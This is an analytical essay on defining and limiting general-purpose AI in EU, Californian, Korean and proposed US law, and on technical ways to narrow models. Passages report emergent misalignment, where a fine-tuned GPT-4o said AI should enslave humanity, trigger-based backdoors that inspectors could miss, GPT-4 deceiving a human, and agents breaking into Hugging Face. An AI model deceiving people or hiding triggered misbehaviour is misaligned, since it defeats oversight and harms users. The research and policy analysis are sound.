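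In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical, two-part test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that implies about 17 trillion tokens, over fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 still passes the threshold, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it has far more parameters. The definition can exclude an exceptionally narrow model that meets both parts of the test, or include an exceptionally general one that meets neither.

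A chatbot is easy to classify as general AI because it generates text, performs many tasks and usually far exceeds the compute threshold.

A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP also meets both parts of the test, because its output is text. But the Commission lists such a model as an example that falls outside the definition, since it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Its other examples include models that play chess, forecast the weather or sharpen images. So when the compute and output test would wrongly count a narrow model as general, the Commission goes back to judging breadth directly. Breadth is easy to judge for a model that only transcribes. It is slightly harder for OpenAI's Whisper, which also identifies the language being spoken and translates it into English, although few people would call that a wide range of tasks.

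A large protein model is the most awkward of the three cases. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It learned by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, structures and descriptions of what proteins do. It is significantly general under the recital's test, with almost a hundred times the required parameters, but not under the guidelines' test, because it produces proteins instead of language or pictures. The guidelines are closer to the ordinary meaning of "generality", and a company can probably rely on them for now, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. If the guidelines are right, a mediocre chatbot has duties that a powerful protein-design tool does not, which is a reasonable result for a rule about breadth but a poor one for a rule about biological weapons.

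The basic duties are fairly light. The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own records will almost never reach that threshold.

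The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The label depends on how capable a model is, and the Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. The Act comes closest to measuring breadth in an annex of criteria for that decision, which include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones and how many businesses use it.

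The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but seems to have left the definition unchanged. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) still gave the original wording and the 10²⁵ presumption that August. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to the whole industry. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers catastrophic risks in far more detail than the Act, therefore binds only the companies that signed it.

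### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Developers of frontier models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

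Generality is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as a frontier model under SB 53. A narrow model doesn't qualify however much computation it uses, and the maker of a chatbot below 10²⁶ FLOP has none of these duties. The word "designed" could be hard to apply, because models pick up skills that nobody planned, as GPT-4 did with chess. The maker of a chatbot could hardly deny designing it for general use, but the maker of a scientific model that unexpectedly became good at other things might reasonably do so.

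South Korea's AI Basic Act also took effect in January 2026. It has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as medicine and lending, and for generative AI, which it defines by the content such systems produce. Its main safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how much harm they might do. Schwab and colleagues checked whether the Korean definitions mention six features of general-purpose AI. They found scale, training on unlabelled data, advanced performance and potential impact, but not the ability to do a variety of tasks.

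The table applies these rules to five models. The last is hypothetical, and shows where the laws really differ.

| Model | EU general-purpose duties | EU systemic-risk duties | California's frontier duties | Korean safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Presumed | No | No |
| Chatbot, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Presumed | Yes | Likely |
| Transcription model, 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
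| Protein model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Protein model, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |

In the EU and California, a developer can avoid the rules by keeping its AI system narrow. In South Korea, that helps only if it also makes the system less risky. A legislature that wanted to encourage narrow AI would do better to follow the EU and California.

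California's two-step definition may spread to federal law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "foundation model", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" among the terms the proposed law would define.

### Definitions that leave out breadth

Many official definitions of general-purpose AI do not mention its generality. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty of what they call AI middle powers, jurisdictions that have influence over AI but no frontier developer. The twenty include Brazil, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the EU, but not the United States or China. In 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills, the researchers found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it. Just over two-thirds of these did not mention the capacity to do a variety of tasks, though 11 of the 17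 jurisdictions with a definition had at least one that did.

Many laws and bills define generative AI instead of general AI, usually by listing what it produces, such as text, images and sound. This is a poor substitute for defining breadth, because a program that only composes piano music is generative but narrow. An agent that can run a company's accounts, warehouse and payroll is broad whether or not it also writes text, so it would be odd if its legal status depended on that.

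The proportion partly reflects Schwab and colleagues' decision to include definitions that only describe generative AI. Eighteen of the 52 definitions had none of the six features for this reason. Roughly half of the remaining 34 mention breadth. The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions covered all six features, which is unsurprising because the researchers based the features partly on the EU Act. Even when those eighteen definitions are excluded, there is no common legal definition of generality for other countries to adopt.

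Only five of the twenty binding laws in the sample define general-purpose AI, while nearly half of the non-binding documents do. Governments seem more willing to define the term when the definition has no legal force. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to target what people do with AI as what the AI can do. A ban on systems that are too general would be one of the less common prohibitions that target capabilities.

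Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four clearly describe a system. The EU is the only one of the twenty to separate the two in binding law. Article 3(66) covers a system if it is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. An airline's chatbot that could only handle bookings would fall outside Article 3(66), even though the model inside it is general. Elsewhere, a court would often have to guess whether a rule applied to the chatbot or the model.

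### "Match or exceed" and "exceed"

The US bill that comes closest to limiting generality is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it on 3 September 2026, before releasing the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and introduced it on 23 September with a different definition of superintelligence.

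The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors' definition was an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's own test covers most domains "or tasks".

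The definition no longer covers a system that only equals people, and a broad range is no longer enough unless it is a majority. For example, a regulator might compare some hypothetical systems with people in ten cognitive domains.

| System | Wording of 3 September | Wording of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in all ten and exceeds them in none | Banned | Allowed |
| Exceeds people in four and is hopeless at six | Banned if four is a "broad range" | Allowed |
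| Exceeds people in six and is hopeless at four | Banned | Banned |
| Exceeds people in one, as AlphaFold does | Allowed | Allowed |

The most important change is in the first row. The earlier wording would have banned AGI, while the later wording bans only more capable systems. The difference may be small in practice, because a system that exactly equals people in everything may never exist. Software that reasons as well as a person normally works much faster and never gets tired, and a court could decide that speed is part of "performance".

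The sponsors' wording was inconsistent from the start. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders issued the same day as the first summary, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The later change may therefore just be a tidier wording rather than a retreat under pressure.

The change also affects how a court would count domains. To prove "most", the prosecution would need a complete list, because showing that a system is ahead in more than half of the domains requires knowing how many there are, whereas to prove a "broad range" it would need to name only enough domains to persuade a judge. Under "most", the two sides would then dispute how to divide up the domains, which have no natural unit. If the test is tasks instead of domains, the list could have thousands of entries.

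Neither published wording specifies which humans to compare AI systems with. A leading chatbot already exceeds an average adult, who knows little law, chemistry or Portuguese, in many domains, but it exceeds the best specialist in far fewer. The choice of standard could decide whether products now on sale are legal, so it matters more than the difference between "match" and "exceed".

The phrase about easy modification is also absent from the statement of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. A ban needs something like it, because a developer could otherwise stay under the threshold by selling a module such as long-term memory separately. But the ban's scope would then depend heavily on the meaning of "easily", since a week of fine-tuning is easy for a laboratory and impossible for most other people.

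The second part of the definition covers a system of any breadth able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This includes systems that a test of breadth alone would miss, because a system could be bad at most tasks and still be able to seize power. Inspectors cannot test for this ability directly, so the department would have to infer it from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and planning.

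### A pause at 10²⁵ operations

The bill's other main provision, which does not depend on any of these words, would immediately pause work on advanced AI, Stan reports. The sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release.

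The bill's threshold is the same as the EU's for systemic risk and a tenth of California's. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the pause would apply to building another model like it. It would also apply to a narrow model trained with that much computation, because the threshold is based only on the number of operations. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. ESM3, a protein model, is well below the threshold, which supports his claim for now, but a protein model trained with ten times as much computation would exceed it. The EU and California avoid this problem by requiring generality as well as computation, and the bill's sponsors could add the same requirement in one sentence.

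According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order that a dangerous existing system be taken off the internet, modified or made inoperative, and companies could forfeit assets connected with a violation.

The bill had little chance of passing in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) pointed to a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrict it. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), were still in committee in December 2026. They lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January,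 but Sanders intends to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump would probably veto the bill even if the new Congress passed it.

### Compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a milder bill a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days and require developers of advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, to take part. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

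S. 2938 would require developers to take the tests but not to pass them, so a developer could still release a model after an alarming government report on it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licences, and develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Office of Sen. Blackburn has summarised another draft bill that contains a programme of the same name.

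S. 2938 arguably has the best definition of superintelligence before Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises it as covering systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. Like the first Sanders wording, it includes systems that only match people, and like the second, it requires ability across most domains, but it adds autonomy and the potential for self-modification. A system that knows everything but only answers questions would not qualify, which is close to Aguirre's view of where the danger lies. The wording matters little in this bill, because the definition only tells officials what to look for. If Congress used it in a ban, developers would fight over each element, and a company could stay legal by showing that its system lacked any one of them.

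### Whether a court could apply the words

Critics of a ban on superintelligence object that the term has no settled legal meaning. TechRadar similarly argues that because computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough tasks becomes unacceptable. Trump has made the term less clear by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, a usage that would cover even spam filters.

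A vague definition is a particular problem in a criminal law. American courts strike down criminal statutes that do not give an ordinary person fair notice of what is forbidden. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not agree on how to estimate the risk. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" could fail for similar reasons, and the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. Courts are more tolerant of vague words when the prosecution has to prove a guilty state of mind. That may help here because, according to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals would face prison only if they violated the law recklessly.

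The lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, disagrees with supporters of a ban who reply that the law already copes with many vague terms. She argues that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to treat AI rules as multinationals treat tax law, staying legal while doing most of what the law was meant to prevent. She mainly criticizes proposals that define AGI as whatever could cause human extinction, because nobody can prove that a system meets that definition until it is too late.

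Hernández wants legislators to ban specific precursors instead, with thresholds as definite as those for nuclear material and missiles, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI she suggests, purely as illustrations, a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She considers compute caps too blunt and too easy to design around.

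The thresholds for plutonium and missiles are weak evidence that a precise number can support a ban. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb and use that figure to plan inspections, but several countries legally own tonnes of it. The missile figures come from a voluntary agreement about exports. Governments mostly use these thresholds to decide what to monitor or which buyers to refuse, much as the EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP.

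The Sanders–Casar bill already tries the precursor approach. Its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" includes, according to Roll Call, the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. Casar described this as a ban on systems that have them. In Stan's milder account, self-modification is a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because even GPT-4 deceived a human in the CAPTCHA test, so a ban on any system capable of deception would outlaw every chatbot on the market.

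Some precursors are much easier to define than others. An inspector can test for self-replication by setting up an isolated network and checking whether a system copies its own weights to a second machine and starts running there. A definition of deception would have to specify a rate and a setting and include a judgement about intent, since bluffing is part of playing poker. A definition of help with weapons would have to compare the system's help with what a student could find in a library. These definitions are possible, and the leading companies' own safety frameworks attempt some of them. But each precursor that a legislature defines precisely makes the law less of a limit on generality, because a narrow biological design tool could have the weapons precursor and a harmless general system might have none.

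Drug law suggests how precise and vague rules could work together. The US government keeps a list of banned chemicals, and in the 1980s chemists began to sell slightly altered versions that were not on it. In 1986 Congress responded by also banning substances "substantially similar" to the worst drugs on the list. The Supreme Court rejected a complaint in 2015 that this law was too vague, partly because prosecutors must prove that defendants knew what they were handling. An AI law could likewise list precise precursors for everyday enforcement and keep a broad phrase like "exceeds human performance across most domains" for companies that deliberately design systems to avoid the list. The broad phrase would then matter only in a few cases, where the company's own emails might show its intent.

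## Whether a model can be made narrow and kept narrow

Developers can comply with a generality limit only if they know how to build a useful model that lacks other skills. They can train a model on one subject from the start, remove skills from a general model, or leave the model general and restrict what customers can do with it. Most experiments on narrowing used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, a small fraction of GPT-3's 175 billion, so nobody knows how well the results carry over to the largest models.

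### Training on one subject from the start

AlphaFold and GraphCast show that a model can be made narrow when its subject has its own kind of data. A model trained without any English text cannot write a phishing email in English, so its developers do not have to prove they removed that skill.

The approach may fail for skills that build on simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). (Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others.) Each example is a string of ones and zeros, and the network has to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions each use a different set of four positions, and a hard version uses all sixteen. A few extra digits at the start indicate which version to solve. The hard version gives a learner almost no clues,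 because someone who knows fifteen of the sixteen digits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the hard version and the easy ones, and 27 learned the hard version, typically within 200 million examples. These networks probably computed the four easy answers in one layer and combined them in the next, which turned a sixteen-digit problem into a four-digit one. That can't be the full explanation, because 19 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the hard version, though much more slowly.

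If real skills are like this, a model might have to learn ordinary English, some arithmetic and a good deal about how people behave before it could learn to draft a contract. Michaud and colleagues admit that the puzzle is contrived and they do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Still, general models have overtaken specialised ones mostly in fields that involve language, which fits the idea.

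How narrow models are made also affects when a limit should apply. A law against broad training would prevent developers from making general models, but also some narrow models that start with broad training. A law that applied only to finished models would let developers train broadly and then narrow the result, provided they could do that reliably.

### Cutting down a general model

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. In the simplest method, a developer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much worse the network gets at the task it is supposed to keep, and deletes the neurons that matter least. If every skill had its own neurons, this would leave a narrow model.

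In practice, skills overlap within a network. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles and then pruned them to keep only one skill. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often recover some of the other one. The amount varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values. When they first trained the network further on the wanted puzzles, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, pruning removed the unwanted skill and they could not recover it.

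They then tried pruning on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They kept the neurons that seemed most useful for predicting Python code and trained the pruned model on more Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked much better than distilling a small model from a larger Llama or training one from scratch. Pruning also beat both alternatives at recognising handwritten even digits. So a company that already has a general model can probably make a small Python model more cheaply by pruning the general one than by training a new one.

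Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so they did not establish that the models were narrow. They also found that, after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important. Apparently their method had not found a separate set of Python neurons, so there is no particular reason to think that it deleted the neurons used for French. The model may still have lost much of its French because it was shrunk and then trained only on code, but a regulator would want this tested.

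How much pruning could narrow a model depends on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to move the ones they want into a smaller network. Michaud and colleagues think it could be hard to make a narrow model equally strong if the general model's abilities come from a single method of reasoning.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

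A developer can also filter the training data so that a model never learns a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with biology that might be relevant to weapons. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and put back the ones that looked harmless. The screening took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

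The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters and did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the version of the biology test that is hardest to pass by guessing, they did no better than chance. This gap in their knowledge remained after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much text in absolute terms, about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens the models originally trained on.

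In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments of words from training data instead of whole documents. A news story may contain only one medical sentence, and models can learn from scraps. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only a seven-thousandth of the computation to match the filtered model's grasp of medical text, compared with about a thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger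 models.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that filtering a skill out of the training data delays the skill more than it prevents it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text from which they had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at everything else. When they put the Rust documents back, the model closed half of that gap with about 2% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13% of the original amount, the share of its Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

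A model can also learn much of a missing skill from related material. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check of a new game, the legal reply these models ranked highest matched the human player's move 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models that had never seen a check had clearly learned a lot about good moves, but they were considerably worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones.

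Filtering therefore leaves a bigger gap in a better model, but the gap is also easier to close. Marosi and Antal found that the further a model had progressed on the rest of its training data, the less data it needed to learn the missing skill. This is a problem for limiting generality, because the most capable filtered models would be the easiest to broaden.

These experiments removed one subject from models that could still do everything else, so the models remained general. Filtering therefore suits a rule about dangerous capabilities much better than a limit on breadth. To make a model narrow this way, a developer would have to filter out nearly all the training data, which amounts to training on one subject from the start.

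### Unlearning and removable modules

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses a skill. A developer might train the model to give random answers on a subject, or to scramble its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. This is attractive because it avoids an expensive new training run.

Unlearning tends to hide skills rather than remove them. Rathi and Radford compared a filtered model with one that had unlearned medicine, and the unlearned model caught up with an ordinary model after about a thirteenth as much further training as the filtered one needed. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related safeguard wore off quickly under further training, even when that training had nothing to do with biology.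 A customer could therefore undo such a safeguard by accident while adapting a model for an unrelated purpose.

Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, might make unlearning last longer. O'Brien and colleagues mention a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters, in which distillation suppressed skills robustly. The new model never acquires whatever is still hidden in the old one's weights.

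Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store each skill. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add several small modules to a network, one for each subject they may later want to remove. When the training text is about virology, the software switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the network only about half the time. When the text is about an ordinary subject, it updates the main network, occasionally with one of the modules switched on, so that the main network learns to work with or without the modules. The developer can then remove most of what the model learned about virology by switching off the virology module.

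Roland and colleagues tried this with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Switching a module off had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run covered all sixteen combinations of the four modules, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each.

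The modules also worked better than filtering when the data was only partly labelled. When only half of the training text had subject labels, a model with its modules switched off was about as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. A model that lacks the restricted knowledge can still score fairly high on this measure, because much of what helps a model to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science.

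This is probably the most useful technique for a company that wants to give a vaccine laboratory abilities that it withholds from the public. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to only a small amount of further training, and they did not turn their models into chatbots, a step that might erode the separation. They also say that skills may overlap too much to separate. Like a filtered model, their model remains general when every module is off.

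### Tuned models and restricted products

Neither fine-tuning a general model nor restricting the product around it makes the model itself narrow.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave what the researchers call misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and have found it in several other models.

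After the fine-tuning, the model was as broad as before. It produced opinions about the future of humanity, which a narrow coding tool would not do, and training on one task had changed how it behaved on others. An earlier paper from the same group, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the apparent motive for writing the code as well as on the code itself. The group also trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and an inspector who did not know the trigger would have missed the misbehavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, so a handful of test questions could also miss it.

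The researchers chose a task that involved harming the user, so their result doesn't show that training a model on tax law would make it malicious. But it undermines one advantage Aguirre claims for narrow AI, that an inspector only has to test it on its own task. An inspector testing a tuned general model has to consider everything the original could do.

Product restrictions, such as the filters on an airline's booking chatbot, are easier to apply. Roland and colleagues object that these restrictions leave the underlying skill intact and that determined users can get around them. How much this matters depends on the product's design. A persistent customer may get an essay out of a chatbot that can reply with any text, but not out of software that only lets the model choose among forty booking actions, however general the model is. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model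 without the airline's software.

Filtering can also lose much of its effect once a model is part of a product. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did poorly on questions about the biology removed from their training data, but they answered well when the test included a passage containing the answer. A search tool could supply such passages, so internet access may make up for much of what filtering removed.

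### Narrow parts in a general whole

Further training can restore breadth to almost any narrowed model if someone has the weights and enough suitable data. But even without further training, a group of narrow models can do general work that none of them could do alone. To organise a conference, for example, a coordinating program could split the job into steps and send them to separate models that translate invitations, plan routes, check the budget and write emails. The program would pass each result to the next model and rerun any step whose result looked wrong.

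In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to develop in roughly this way and thought it offered a safer path than a single superintelligent agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service in his sense as one that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time, as when a translation service finishes a document and stops. The collection of services as a whole would be generally intelligent, and it could keep growing as AI took over more of the research needed to create new services. Some services might be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

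Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought such services might be safer and easier to control than an all-purpose agent, but worried that people would misuse them. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, explained that once services automate AI research, they could bring about an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a single general agent. Drexler's path might therefore still lead to very rapid progress. Another objection is that people will want agents even if the economy doesn't need them, because a machine that can be told to make money by any available means would be extremely valuable to its owner.

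Later critics noted that the report said little about foundation models. In 2019 it was natural to imagine that developers would train a separate model for each service. Today a company is more likely to build twenty services by giving the same general model twenty sets of instructions. The services may still have limited tasks and permissions, which has some value, but the system is no longer made of narrow models.

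A system made only of narrow models has practical disadvantages. If a job needs ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time unless the coordinating program catches the mistakes. That program also has to interpret the user's requests, and it probably needs a fairly general model to do so if it accepts any request in ordinary language. A fixed menu would allow a simple program, but the system could then do only what is on the menu.

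The most important component for a regulator may be the service that creates new services. The collection would otherwise have a large but fixed range of skills, but this service lets it respond to an unfamiliar request by training or buying the model it lacks. The system then begins to resemble the fast learner that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build. A law could require a person to approve each new service. That would be easier to apply than a count of the system's skills, though an owner in a hurry might approve everything.

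### The model, the system or the operator

A limit on generality can apply to models or to systems, and the choice can reverse the result. The table compares a ban on overly broad models with a ban on overly broad systems.

| Case | Ban on broad models | Ban on broad systems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed |
| Booking chatbot built on a general model | Banned | Allowed |
| Twenty narrow models run by a coordinating program | Allowed | Banned |
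| General model in a laboratory, with no product yet | Banned | Allowed, unless the developer's own test software counts as a system |

A ban on broad models would prohibit a booking chatbot built on one, which hardly anyone fears, and allow a combination of narrow models that might do anything. A ban on broad systems handles both cases better, but it could miss an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents were running on one when they broke into Hugging Face. It would also achieve little once a developer had published the weights of a general model, because anyone could then build a broader system around them.

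A better approach would put the main duty on the operator, whoever runs the system and decides what it can connect to. The operator would declare a range of tasks, keep the system within that range and get approval before adding tools or services. It would also have to retest the system after any fine-tuning and keep the weights secure. A laboratory that runs an unreleased model on its own computers would count as an operator and have the same duties. Regulators would judge breadth by what the whole system can do, so they would not have to decide whether the model inside the booking chatbot is narrow.

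The breadth of the model itself would still matter if a developer wanted to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could become an operator. A regulator would then need to know how hard it would be to broaden the model. On present evidence, restrictions on the product would provide no protection, and unlearning would provide very little. A model that had never learned the other skills would take longer to broaden, though the difference would be smaller if it was already good at related things.

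This arrangement allows a general model to exist, so people who think that no operator can safely control a sufficiently capable one will not accept it. They need a limit on training, which would also rule out any narrow models that can only be made by training broadly first.

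## Whether a limit could be enforced, and what it would cost

A limit on training works only if someone outside the company can check what the company trained. Outsiders can't easily tell how general a system is, so most proposals measure the computation used in training instead, which can be traced through chip orders and electricity bills. Regulators have other options, but each fails for a different reason.

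### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | What the regulator must observe | Who can evade it | What it forbids or deters by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested breadth threshold | Results on a wide range of tasks, with enough access to detect deliberate failure | Developers who train a model to do badly or sell the missing part separately | Broad but weak assistants |
| Compute cap | Every operation that went into training | States with their own chips, and developers with more efficient methods | Very large climate or protein models |
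| Heavier liability for general systems | Harm, and which company caused it | Companies too small to pay or beyond the reach of the courts | Useful products whose makers fear one ruinous lawsuit |
| Licence for each purpose | What every customer does with the model | Customers who put a licensed product to another use | Harmless uses that nobody has applied for |
| Limits on training data | Trillions of words, and any data added later | Anyone who fine-tunes the finished model | Narrow models that need broad training first |

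Licensing AI systems for each purpose would resemble American drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and about a fifth of prescriptions are for unapproved uses. Unapproved use would be far more common with a general model, because a customer can change the model's purpose by typing one sentence. Detecting such use would require reading what customers type.

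Liability could be enforced without inspectors, but a court would have to trace the harm to its source. Wang and colleagues point out that courts rarely blame the maker of a general-purpose product for what people do with it. People don't sue a telephone company over a fraud planned by phone, for example. American law holds the supplier of a defective component liable, but a court must still be able to tell the component from the finished product. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model, the original no longer exists as a separate part. Aguirre wants joint and several liability, which would leave the companies, rather than the victim, to work out how much each was responsible.

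A limit's penalties matter as much as its definitions. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* warns that a ban modelled on the European AI Act would probably rely on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense. The Act's existing prohibitions apply only when a company sells or uses a system, so they do not stop the company from building one.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

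*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for counting the computation used in training. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. A developer that cuts computation to evade the rule, without improving its methods, gets a worse model, whereas it can lower a test score without making the model worse. The rule also mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million at the rental prices the paper assumed.

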